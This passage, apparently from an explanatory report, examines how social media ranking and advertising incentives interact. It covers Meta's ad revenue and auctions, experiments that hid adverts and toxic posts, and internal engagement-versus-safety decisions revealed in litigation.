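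Cleaner feeds also reduced the toxicity of people's own posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. In the Bluesky experiment, however, a more toxic feed didn't significantly change what people posted. The Bluesky users were already less inclined to engage with toxic posts, so there may have been less behaviour to change.

Hostility doesn't always increase use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds for a week. Usual measures of engagement didn't change significantly. But a week is short, and moving a post is milder than hiding it. The X experiment also targeted only partisan hostility, while the earlier one targeted rudeness of any kind, including plain swearing. A platform could perhaps reduce political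 hostility without losing much engagement, even if removing every insult would lower it.

### When an attack is also agreeable

A post that attacks the reader's opponents can be both hostile and agreeable, and much of the hostility in Twitter's ranked feed fits this description. In that feed, 46% of political tweets were hostile to a political group, but only 16% came from the other side. Even if every tweet from the other side was hostile, at least 30% of political tweets were hostile and came from the reader's own side or from moderates, which is about two-thirds of all the hostile ones. Readers also felt better about their own side after reading the ranked tweets. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what readers wanted, the attacks on readers' opponents stayed in the feed.

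Facebook's data show a similar pattern. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%, the share of uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81%. If each type of source stayed as uncivil as before, about 4% of posts from like-minded sources were uncivil, compared with about 2% of the rest. The rest included many posts from sources with no clear politics, so this doesn't show that people's own side was ruder than their opponents. Some of the rudeness may have had nothing to do with politics.

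*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies using simulated feeds, with 7,295 participants in total, in which engagement-based ranking also favoured political posts that were moral, emotional and aligned with the participant's own side. Much of the outrage on Bluesky probably fits this pattern too. Its users lean left and Donald Trump had just won the election, so a typical angry post would have suited the Democrats in the study but been an attack on the Republicans.

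But this reading explains the hostility already in people's feeds better than it explains what ranking adds. Twitter's algorithm raised the share of hostile political tweets by eight percentage points. It also raised the share from the other side by five points, but the share from the reader's own side by only two. Some of the extra hostility was therefore probably aimed at the reader. That would help explain why people liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, and it fits the finding that people are more likely to comment on posts they disagree with. An algorithm that rewards replies may therefore show people attacks they want to answer as well as attacks they enjoy.

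## How attention becomes advertising revenue

A platform can sell adverts beside posts that please or annoy users, as long as they keep scrolling. Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% on a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

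### Four numbers behind the revenue

Advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

advertising revenue = users × items each user sees × ad load × price per advert

The ranking algorithm mainly affects how many items people see, by giving them reasons to keep scrolling and to come back. The company chooses the ad load, which is the share of those items that are adverts, and the price of each advert depends on what advertisers bid.

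Meta doesn't publish all four. It reports how many people use at least one of its apps each day, and how much the number of adverts shown and their average price have changed from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Daily users | Adverts shown | Price per advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.54 billion | +14% | +10% |
| Q4 2025 | 3.58 billion | +18% | +6% |
| Q1 2026 | 3.56 billion | +19% | +12% |
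| Q2 2026 | 3.60 billion | +14% | +12% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.64 billion | +10% | +14% |

Most of these figures come from Meta's earnings releases. The price rise for the third quarter of 2025 is from PPC Land, and the latest user count is from Hutchinson (2026), *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*.

In the latest quarter, Meta showed 10% more adverts at a 14% higher price, which together explain the 26% growth apart from rounding (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). Daily users rose by about 3%, so each user saw roughly 7% more adverts. Meta's figures don't show whether people looked at more items or whether a larger share of the items were adverts. Some of the increase may also come from the new advert placements that Hutchinson notes Meta has been adding. The higher price accounts for more than half of the growth, and extra scrolling can account directly for only a modest part.

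Meta says its algorithms increase use. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said better recommendations had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook, and that time spent on Instagram videos had risen by more than 30% in a year. In October 2026 the company again credited its recommendation and advertising systems with helping to increase engagement and revenue, but EconoTimes notes that it didn't say how much of the growth came from them.

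Advertising prices rose most in Meta's richest market, the US and Canada, where *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports an increase of 23%. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that online shops were the largest source of growth in advertising. Meta also said that businesses which followed its AI assistant's advice got nearly 5% more sales or other results for the same cost per result, and spent 9% more than similar businesses that didn't use it. Businesses that chose to use the assistant may have been growing faster anyway, but the figures fit the explanation that prices are rising because advertisers pay more when adverts work better.

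Meta's advertising revenue for the quarter works out at about $17 per daily user, or 19 cents a day. That average includes people who only use WhatsApp and people in countries where adverts are cheap, so an American who scrolls through Instagram every evening brings in far more. Meta's operating profit for the quarter was $13.0 billion. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts it at $22.9 billion without a one-off charge for a legal settlement.

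### The ad auction

Platforms usually sell places in the feed through automated auctions that run as people scroll. An advertiser chooses whom to reach, what it wants them to do (visit a website, for example, or buy something) and how much it will pay for that. Meta then compares the competing adverts with a formula that resembles the one for ranking posts:

total value = bid × predicted probability of the action + quality

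The quality term is lower for adverts that people tend to hide or report, so an advertiser with an irritating advert has to bid more for the same place.

A shoe shop and a bank might compete to advertise to a woman who runs. The shop bids $20 for a sale, and Meta predicts a 0.3% chance that she will buy. With a quality term worth half a cent, the shop's advert scores 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 cents. The bank bids $50 for a new account, and Meta predicts a 0.08% chance that she will open one. With a quality term worth one cent, the bank's advert scores 4 + 1 = 5 cents. The shop wins, and if it only has to pay enough to match the bank's score, it pays 4.5 cents on average each time Meta shows the advert.

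If Meta didn't know that she runs, it might estimate the chance of a sale at 0.1%. The shop's advert would then score only 2.5 cents, and the bank would win and pay 1.5 cents. Knowing that she runs triples what Meta earns from the same place in the feed.

Better information can also lower the price. If Meta learned that the woman had just opened an account elsewhere, the bank's score would fall sharply and the shop could win very cheaply. A platform therefore gains most from knowing people's tastes when several advertisers want to reach the same people.

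### Hiding adverts on Facebook

Economists often treat the attention that adverts take up as the price of using a platform. If so, people should use a platform more when it shows them fewer adverts. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,810 American Facebook users. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the experiment that hid toxic posts.

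The researchers recruited people through adverts on Facebook between June and December 2024, which ensured that nobody in the study was already blocking adverts there. Participants installed a browser extension without knowing that the study was about advertising. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups.

The extension hid nearly all adverts for one group, while a control group saw the usual feed. For another group, it replaced each advert with one that Facebook had recently chosen for a different user, so people saw as many adverts but poorly targeted ones. That group had its own control group, for whom the extension replaced each advert with itself, in case the replacement process affected behaviour. The main test lasted six weeks, and the extension kept running for about thirteen more.

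Before the test, adverts made up about 13% of the items in participants' Facebook feeds, compared with an average of 11% on X and 9% on Reddit.

Hiding adverts cut ad load by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook, an increase of about 40 seconds a day that wasn't statistically significant. They saw 9% more posts and comments. They may have scrolled about as far as before, with posts where the adverts used to be. The effects stayed small over the nineteen weeks. When the researchers used statistical methods that give less weight to extremely heavy users, the increase in time was significant, at about 1.6 minutes a day in the long run.

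The elasticity of use with respect to ad load (the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in ad load) was −0.07, or −0.16 with one of the alternative methods. At −0.07, a 10% rise in ad load would reduce use by 0.7%.

The participants used Facebook on desktop computers and had responded to an advert, so they may tolerate adverts better than most people. A much larger experiment suggests that this didn't affect the result much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which Facebook removed adverts for a random 0.5% of all its users for nine years, on phones as well as computers. The elasticity was similar in size, at 0.094. Removing adverts didn't change how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for a while in either experiment.

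### When the adverts are badly targeted

In the first six weeks, showing Facebook users other people's adverts instead of their own had no clear effect on their use of Facebook, but they clicked on fewer adverts (by 0.25 SD). Over nineteen weeks, they spent 13% less time on Facebook and saw 13% fewer posts. The researchers suggest that people only gradually noticed that the adverts had become less relevant.

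Making adverts less relevant had a larger effect than removing nearly all of them, which is odd. One explanation is that people barely mind well-targeted adverts, and sometimes find them useful, but are put off by irrelevant ones. But the estimated 13% fall is less certain than it looks. It amounts to only 0.05 standard deviations, because people's use of Facebook varies so much. With a more cautious method of calculating the margin of error, the fall was statistically significant only after the researchers had also reduced the influence of extreme values. Badly targeted adverts also didn't change how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook.

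Facebook's software kept supplying the same number of adverts to people who never saw them. When people saw other users' adverts, it began selecting slightly less targeted adverts for them, presumably because it was learning from their reactions to adverts it hadn't picked.

### More scrolling or more adverts?

A platform can show people more adverts by getting them to scroll further or by raising the ad load. The measured elasticities make it possible to compare the two. A user who sees 240 items a day at a 13% ad load sees about 31 adverts. The table shows the effect of a ranking change that adds 5% to use, and of a 5% increase in the ad load, to 13.65%.

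| Change | Items a day | Adverts a day | Extra adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 31.2 | – |
| Ranking adds 5% to use | 252 | 32.8 | 1.6 |
| Higher ad load, elasticity −0.07 | 239.2 | 32.6 | 1.4 |
| Higher ad load, elasticity −0.16 | 238.1 | 32.5 | 1.3 |

At the lower elasticity, the company could match the gain from better ranking by raising the ad load from 13% to 13.7%. Few users would notice, and the company wouldn't have to make the feed more absorbing. For Meta as a whole, 5% more adverts at the same price would be worth about $3 billion a quarter.

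If the elasticity were this low at every ad load, a company that wanted to show as many adverts as possible would keep adding them until they nearly filled the feed. No platform does that, so something must make further adverts less attractive to the company. Both experiments removed adverts, and people may react more strongly to a feed with twice as many. The price of each advert would probably fall too, because the company would have to sell the extra places to advertisers who would pay less. Extra scrolling can also lower the price by creating more places to sell.

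In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, a profit-maximising company shows fewer adverts to people who are sensitive to them and to people whose presence keeps others on the platform. The data fit this pattern. Participants whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to adverts had ad loads nearly two percentage points lower than the rest. Those with more Facebook friends also saw fewer adverts, while people who were worth more to advertisers saw more of them.

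About two-thirds of the variation in ad load on Facebook was between people rather than from day to day. The researchers see this as a sign that Facebook charges people different "attention prices". But age, the best predictor they tested, explained less than 1% of the variation. Some of the differences between people could reflect whom advertisers wanted to reach that month.

A company therefore has reasons to want both more scrolling and more adverts. More scrolling also provides more data, and the company can encourage it without making the feed seem worse to users. But the low elasticity suggests that a platform can keep its advertising income without pleasing its users all the time.

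### Does agreeable content serve advertisers?

Agreeable content could help advertisers and platforms by keeping people in the feed longer, revealing their tastes, or placing ads among pleasant posts. Some of these effects have much stronger evidence than others.

Longer sessions almost necessarily mean more adverts, as long as the ad load stays the same. It is less clear that agreeable posts make sessions longer. Zuckerberg's figure of 5% suggests that fitting a feed to people's tastes does, though it comes from the company and covers recommendations of every kind. The evidence on political agreement suggests otherwise. In the experiments on Facebook, cutting like-minded posts had no significant effect on the time people spent there, whereas hiding toxic posts reduced both their time and the number of adverts they saw. The clearest experimental link between a type of content and the number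 of adverts people see is therefore for toxic posts, though some of those were probably agreeable too.

There is better evidence that knowing people's tastes is valuable. People clicked on fewer adverts when the adverts had been chosen for someone else. In *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) also cites an estimate that Meta lost $10 billion in revenue after Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users across apps. But that loss came from losing data from outside Meta's apps, such as what people bought elsewhere.

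An agreeable feed may not reveal more about people than a varied one. If a woman watches twenty videos about running, the platform learns little from the twentieth, and it may never find out that she is also thinking of buying a piano. A feed that sometimes showed her unfamiliar subjects could give advertisers more information. Some of what a platform learns about her, such as her political opinions, may be of no use to an advertiser like a shoe shop.

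The effect of pleasant surroundings is the hardest of the three to assess. People may transfer some of the good feeling from a post to the advert below it, or they may be enjoying the posts too much to look at the advert. A proper test would show the same advert beside friendly posts to some people and beside hostile posts to others, then compare what they thought of the brand and whether they bought anything. Neither of the experiments on Facebook's adverts varied the posts.

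Companies behave as if the content around an advert matters. X, for example, may move posts so that adverts appear next to suitable ones. Meta sells "partnership ads", which companies run together with creators. According to Rijo, these bring in over $15 billion a year at the current rate. That is about 6% of Meta's advertising revenue, and it had almost doubled in a year. Advertisers are evidently willing to pay to be associated with people users already like. But creators also give brands credibility and access to particular audiences, so the figure doesn't measure how much the pleasant mood is worth.

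### When advertisers object

Platforms and advertisers both benefit when an advert leads to a sale, but their interests differ over the content around it. If an angry argument keeps someone scrolling past three more adverts, the platform earns money from all three. The advertisers get three more views, but the viewer may not be in the mood to shop, and a customer might post a screenshot of an advertiser's brand beside an insult. The industry calls the effort to avoid such placements "brand safety".

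In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook as part of Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign that accused the company of doing too little about hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter still rose by 22%. A boycott by famous brands has limited effect on a company with millions of small advertisers, many of which depend on it to find customers. Nearly 10 million advertisers now use Meta's AI tools for making adverts.

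X was more vulnerable. Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, IBM, Apple, Disney and other companies stopped advertising there after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the campaign group Media Matters reported finding adverts beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued Media Matters, accusing it of manipulating the feed to make the adverts appear beside those posts.

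These withdrawals show that advertisers fear for their reputations, but don't prove that adverts beside hostile posts sell less. In 2023 companies were also reacting to what the owner of X had said. The protests also concerned hate speech and extremism, which are a small part of what makes a feed unpleasant. A feed full of ordinary political sneering may never trouble an advertiser, particularly an online shop that judges its adverts by the sales they bring in.

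Advertisers can also protect their brands by having platforms keep adverts away from the worst posts, but this doesn't change which posts users see. The platform can still use a hostile post to hold someone's attention and show them an advert a little further down.

### Would subscriptions change the incentive?

A company that charges a subscription earns the same from someone who scrolls for ten minutes a day as from someone who scrolls for two hours. It therefore has less reason to favour posts that hold people's attention without being worth their time. Some incentive would remain, because people who seldom use a service are more likely to cancel it.

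Social media companies earn little from subscriptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising and $1.0 billion from its apps' other sales, including subscriptions and paid messaging on WhatsApp (Meta, 2026).

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their experiment to simulate a Facebook with no adverts and a single subscription price. Profits were slightly lower than with adverts, though the difference was within the margin of error. Users were worse off because people react much more strongly to having to pay than to seeing adverts. Many would leave, and the platform would become less valuable to those who stayed. The main advantage of advertising for the company was that it could charge advertisers different prices for reaching different people. The researchers conclude that advertising doesn't appear to dominate because it exploits users.

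That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. To estimate what people would pay for Facebook, the researchers took the amount participants wanted to give it up for four weeks and multiplied it by 0.05, a ratio from earlier research. They assumed, in other words, that someone who wanted $100 to give up Facebook would pay only $5 to keep it. If the true ratio were 0.1, people would pay about twice as much, and subscriptions would look considerably more profitable.

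The researchers acknowledge that their simulation also assumes the quality of posts stays the same however the company makes money. It can therefore show whether people would prefer a given feed with advertising or with a subscription, but not whether a subscription would lead to a better feed.

Suppose a company can rank its feed in two ways. People see 240 items a day in the calmer feed and would pay $6 a month for it. They see 252 items in the more provocative feed but like it less, and would pay only $4. If 13% of items are adverts and each advert earns 0.6 cents (about 19 cents a day divided by 31 adverts), the calmer feed earns $5.62 per user a month from adverts and the provocative one earns $5.90. A company that sells adverts would choose the provocative feed for the extra 28 cents, even though it is worth $2 less to each user. A company that sells subscriptions would choose the calmer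 feed because users would pay more for it.

Economists whose models allow content to change have reached less favourable conclusions about advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite models by Liu and colleagues (2022) and Acemoglu and colleagues (2024) as examples of work linking advertising to the spread of harmful content. The experiment with toxic posts suggests that the conflict in the example is real, but the evidence is mixed on whether those posts make users worse off.

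The two approaches are compatible. Users may well prefer free apps with adverts to paying for the same feed, and still get a worse feed because of the adverts. Which effect is larger depends on how much a company would change its ranking if it stopped selling adverts, which none of these studies measured.

Companies can also offer both a free version with adverts and a paid version without them. Since November 2023, Meta has let people in the European Union pay to use Facebook and Instagram without adverts. It originally charged €9.99 a month on the web, and a year later cut the price to €5.99. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a similar choice and found that about 17% of users would subscribe, and that offering the choice would have almost no effect on profits, time spent or users' overall benefit.

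A paid option like this does little to change the company's incentive to rank posts by engagement. If 83% of users still see adverts, that incentive is almost as strong as before. The company also has no particular reason to build a different ranking algorithm for the 17% who pay to avoid adverts.

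## How companies weigh engagement against other goals

Advertising gives a platform a reason to keep people scrolling, but managers have to decide with each change how much engagement to give up for other goals. Most public evidence on how they decide comes from Meta, because employees have leaked its documents and courts have made it hand over many more.

The largest collection of quotations from the companies' internal documents is in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief filed by lawyers for six American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. It quotes hundreds of these documents and many depositions, which are sworn interviews before a trial. But the lawyers chose the quotations, some only a few words long, and wrote the argument around them. In February 2026 the judge let a first district's case go to trial,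 as Atkins (2026) reports in *Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial*. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to consider, but did not decide whether the districts' account is correct.

### How a ranking change gets approved

Engineers who want to change a ranking algorithm normally start by running an A/B test on a small, random group of users for a few weeks. The team tries to raise some measures, such as time spent, the number of people who open the app each day, and the number of times they open it ("sessions"). It sets limits on other measures to reduce harm, so a change might fail if, for example, it raised views of bullying posts by more than a set amount. When the measures conflict, managers decide whether to launch the change.

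The gains at stake are often tiny in percentage terms. The districts' lawyers quote a message in which a Meta employee is delighted that a ranking team has added 0.1% to daily users every six months. With two billion daily users, 0.1% is two million people.

The limits on harm are similarly small. According to the school districts' brief, a technical document allowed ranking changes to worsen safety by 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. The districts call this shocking. The higher limit may have a statistical reason, since tests include fewer teenagers and their results are noisier, but it still allows more harm. Small increases in harm also add up. According to an internal slide, Meta launched more than 100 changes in the first half of 2021, while it was building up Reels, and 17 of them made safety measures worse. A witness testified that Meta hadn't tested how the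 changes would interact. If 17 changes each used the whole allowance, safety would worsen by about 4% for teenagers.

In August 2020 Instagram considered making teenagers' accounts private by default. According to an internal document, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended doing so. Only the growth team was opposed, because it expected the change to reduce Instagram's daily teenage users by 2.2% within five years. Meta had estimated that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. It didn't launch the feature that year, but in 2021 it launched a narrower version for new users under 16.

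### Why slow effects lose to fast ones

A platform logs every session automatically, but to find out how people feel it has to ask them, and few answer. Suppose a test has a million users in each group, of whom 5,000 in each group complete a survey. In standard deviations, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(2 / people measured in each group)

The margin of error is about 0.003 SD for sessions and 0.04 SD for the survey. Suppose a change makes people open the app slightly less (by 0.01 SD) but feel better (by 0.02 SD). The team can be sure that sessions fell. The gain in wellbeing is twice as large as that drop but only half the survey's margin of error, so the team will report no significant effect on wellbeing. A manager who looks only at significant results will see fewer sessions and no benefit.

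Instagram's trial of hidden like counts had a similar imbalance. One employee complained afterwards that the company had set the bar for improvements in wellbeing "too high to be achievable".

Other effects can be measured but take time to appear. In the experiment with badly targeted adverts, the fall in Facebook use showed up only over nineteen weeks, so a six-week test would have missed it.

### The 2018 formula

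Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula was partly an attempt to look beyond such measures. In January 2018 Zuckerberg said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", Fortune reported. Facebook pointed to research suggesting that passively consuming professional content was bad for people's mental health.

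The company also had a commercial worry, because engagement had been falling and video had made the decline worse. Ingram quotes a 2020 memo in which a Facebook data scientist wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". Getting friends to comment on one another's posts promised to improve both wellbeing and engagement, so Facebook could have sincerely wanted both.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were going viral and that publishers now had a reason to make more of them. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports his example, a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts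 about self-care and animals did poorly.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational. A team of data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot.

In an October 2021 memo, written ahead of further news coverage of the change, Facebook argued that social media was not the main cause of polarisation. It said that polarisation in the US had been rising for decades before social media, and had fallen in some countries where many people used it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that social media is the main cause, but Facebook's formula could still have rewarded angry posts.

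Eli Pariser, who popularised the idea of the filter bubble, had discussed polarisation with Facebook officials. In the WSJ's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), he described "really sincere" soul-searching at the company after the 2016 election. He said this began to change in March 2018, when the company was in trouble over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

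### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate a post bad if it had reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) draws on an internal summary of the results to describe what the company did next.

A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down people's feeds. People saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. So the team tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved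 it.

This is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off because it comes from the people who ran the test. It also shows that Facebook was willing to reduce harmful posts when doing so had no measurable downside. A company spokesman said that Facebook never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. That could be true even here, since Facebook decided against the first version because of its effect on sessions, but the summary shows how much sessions mattered.

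Some proposals may have failed for political reasons instead. Facebook developed a tool to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that provoke many hateful comments, but used it only in groups, not on pages. Two people familiar with the decision told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found the tool would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this, saying the tool could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments and that opponents could spam a page to reduce its reach.

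### Targets for time spent

In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in the case of a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had harmed her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed him a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Another document included a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, though the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago, according to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’*. The jury found against both companies the following month, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

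Zuckerberg had told Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. In court he said that Meta had set such goals early on, but that he later replaced them with a focus on "utility and value". His account has some support, because most of the documents about time spent were from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

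But Lanier also showed the jury later "milestones", in which average daily use of Instagram rose 15%, from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. In Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg describes time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable.

A milestone could be just a forecast, which a company needs to plan how many adverts it can sell. It works as a target if people's pay or promotion depends on it. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified in the school districts' case that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement. But Simons was describing Facebook in earlier years, so his testimony doesn't establish how Instagram used its milestones.

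Zuckerberg told the jury that if something is valuable, people will do it more. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted. Zuckerberg replied that this "can be true", but that he didn't think it applied here. Time spent would rise in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### A break reminder that stayed off by default

In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, which suggests that people pause after a long session. Users had to find the setting and turn it on. According to documents in the school districts' brief, the team couldn't test a version that was on by default for new teenage users. Managers considered such a feature a "one-way door", because removing it after launch would look bad. Meta therefore never found out how much the default would have reduced use or helped teenagers.

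George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, gave similar testimony in August 2026 at a trial in Oakland, where four states were suing Meta (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*). He said Meta had refused to turn the reminder on by default because doing so would lower its core metrics. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, several levels of managers would have had to explain any sharp fall in those metrics to their own bosses.

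Volichenko said that only about two in 1,000 teenage users took up the features for limiting excessive use. Meta had announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be right, because Meta's leaves out everyone who never set a reminder. ABC11's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected in court to the emphasis on low use. Low use shows that the features helped few people, but not that few people wanted them, since most people never change their settings.

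### The study that Meta stopped

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, with the research company Nielsen. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as normal. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then halted the project.

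The school districts allege that Meta buried the result. The documents their lawyers quote show that employees disagreed about it. Meta said that negative media coverage of the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked whether Meta could really claim that this explained the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping bad results private would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

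Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In a longer reply that LegalReader quotes, he said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome "expectation effects", and that it couldn't.

This is a real problem because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. But the flaw makes the pilot inconclusive and doesn't show that Facebook is harmless. Meta could have tried another design, such as changing people's feeds without telling them exactly how. The brief also gives no effect sizes or number of participants for the pilot, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was.

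The districts also accuse Meta of lying to the Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether the company could determine if greater use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered no. The pilot only weakly supports this accusation, because the results the lawyers quote don't single out teenage girls. The lawyers also cite 2019 research in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. That is closer to the senators' question, but it shows what young people believed, not whether heavier users were more depressed.

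When a company stops such research, its managers later have less evidence of harm to weigh against a fall in sessions. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed other internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

### When Facebook accepted less engagement

In late January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion or so daily users. The figure is the company's own, but executives have little reason to exaggerate a fall in use to investors. This is the clearest case here of a platform knowingly accepting a drop in the time people spend on it.

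Facebook may have expected to benefit from showing fewer viral videos. Zuckerberg said that the focus on meaningful connections would make the business stronger in the long term. If viral videos were crowding out conversations between friends, the company was giving up some video viewing partly to protect those conversations.

In November 2020, as false claims about the presidential election spread, Facebook also changed its news feed without knowing how much engagement it might lose. Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's scores for the quality of news publishers, so people saw more from mainstream outlets and less from highly partisan pages. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

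Facebook's reduction of political posts in feeds lasted longer. The company began it in 2021, saying that users had asked for less politics. It also hoped that happier users would use Facebook more. But engagement didn't rise, and Facebook gradually put some political posts back, according to documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal and summarised by Social Media Today.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring political posts back more fully on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, its rival to X. Zuckerberg said users had started asking for them again. Meta also announced the end of its US fact-checking programme at the same time, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, so it may also have been trying to please the new government. The documents on engagement help explain the earlier, gradual return of political posts better than they explain this announcement.

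### Short-term engagement and long-term use

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he didn't care about the next quarter, and that building a lasting platform meant giving people a good experience. Suppose a ranking change immediately makes each user spend 1% more time on an app, but annoys people, so that an extra 0.1% of users leave each month. Total time is up 0.9% after one month, back to its original level after ten months, and down 1.4% after two years. The change would look like a success in a four-week test, but a company that cared only about long-term profit should reject it.

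Some people inside the companies share this concern. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* notes that Meta and other platforms have been working to give users' direct feedback more influence over recommendations. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a workshop that included representatives of seven large platforms. It concludes that using signals other than engagement could benefit both platforms and society, but that companies struggle to collect enough good data.

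People may use a product for years without being better off for it. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, so the company may gain little now from keeping them scrolling. But according to an estimate in an internal document in the school districts' case, someone who joins Facebook at 13 is worth about $350 over their lifetime, more than someone who joins later in their teens, because such users tend to stay for so long. Most of that money would come after they had grown up. A company that plans decades ahead therefore has more reason to attract teenagers than one that thinks only about this year's profits.

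People can also keep returning to an app out of habit. In December 2020 a senior Meta data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience warned colleagues that some users were clearly addicted, and that aiming for more sessions gave the company a reason to make its products "more addictive, without providing much more value". Even if Meta tracked such users for years, it would count them as successes in its retention figures.

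## Effects on beliefs and political attitudes

A post that fits a reader's beliefs might strengthen them, or it might have no effect because the reader already held them firmly. Researchers have tried to find out by changing people's feeds for weeks or months and then asking them about politics. Most of these experiments had very little effect on people's views, even though they greatly changed what people saw. The clearest exceptions are two experiments on X, one of which shifted opinions on policy and current events, while the other shifted feelings about the opposing party.

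### Three months with a chronological feed

Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents in 2021, was among those who suggested improving Facebook with a chronological feed, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. Academics working with Meta had already tested one during the 2020 presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months from late September, while other participants kept their ranked feeds.

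The table shows how the two Facebook feeds differed. The first two rows come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The other rows use averages and percentage changes from the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
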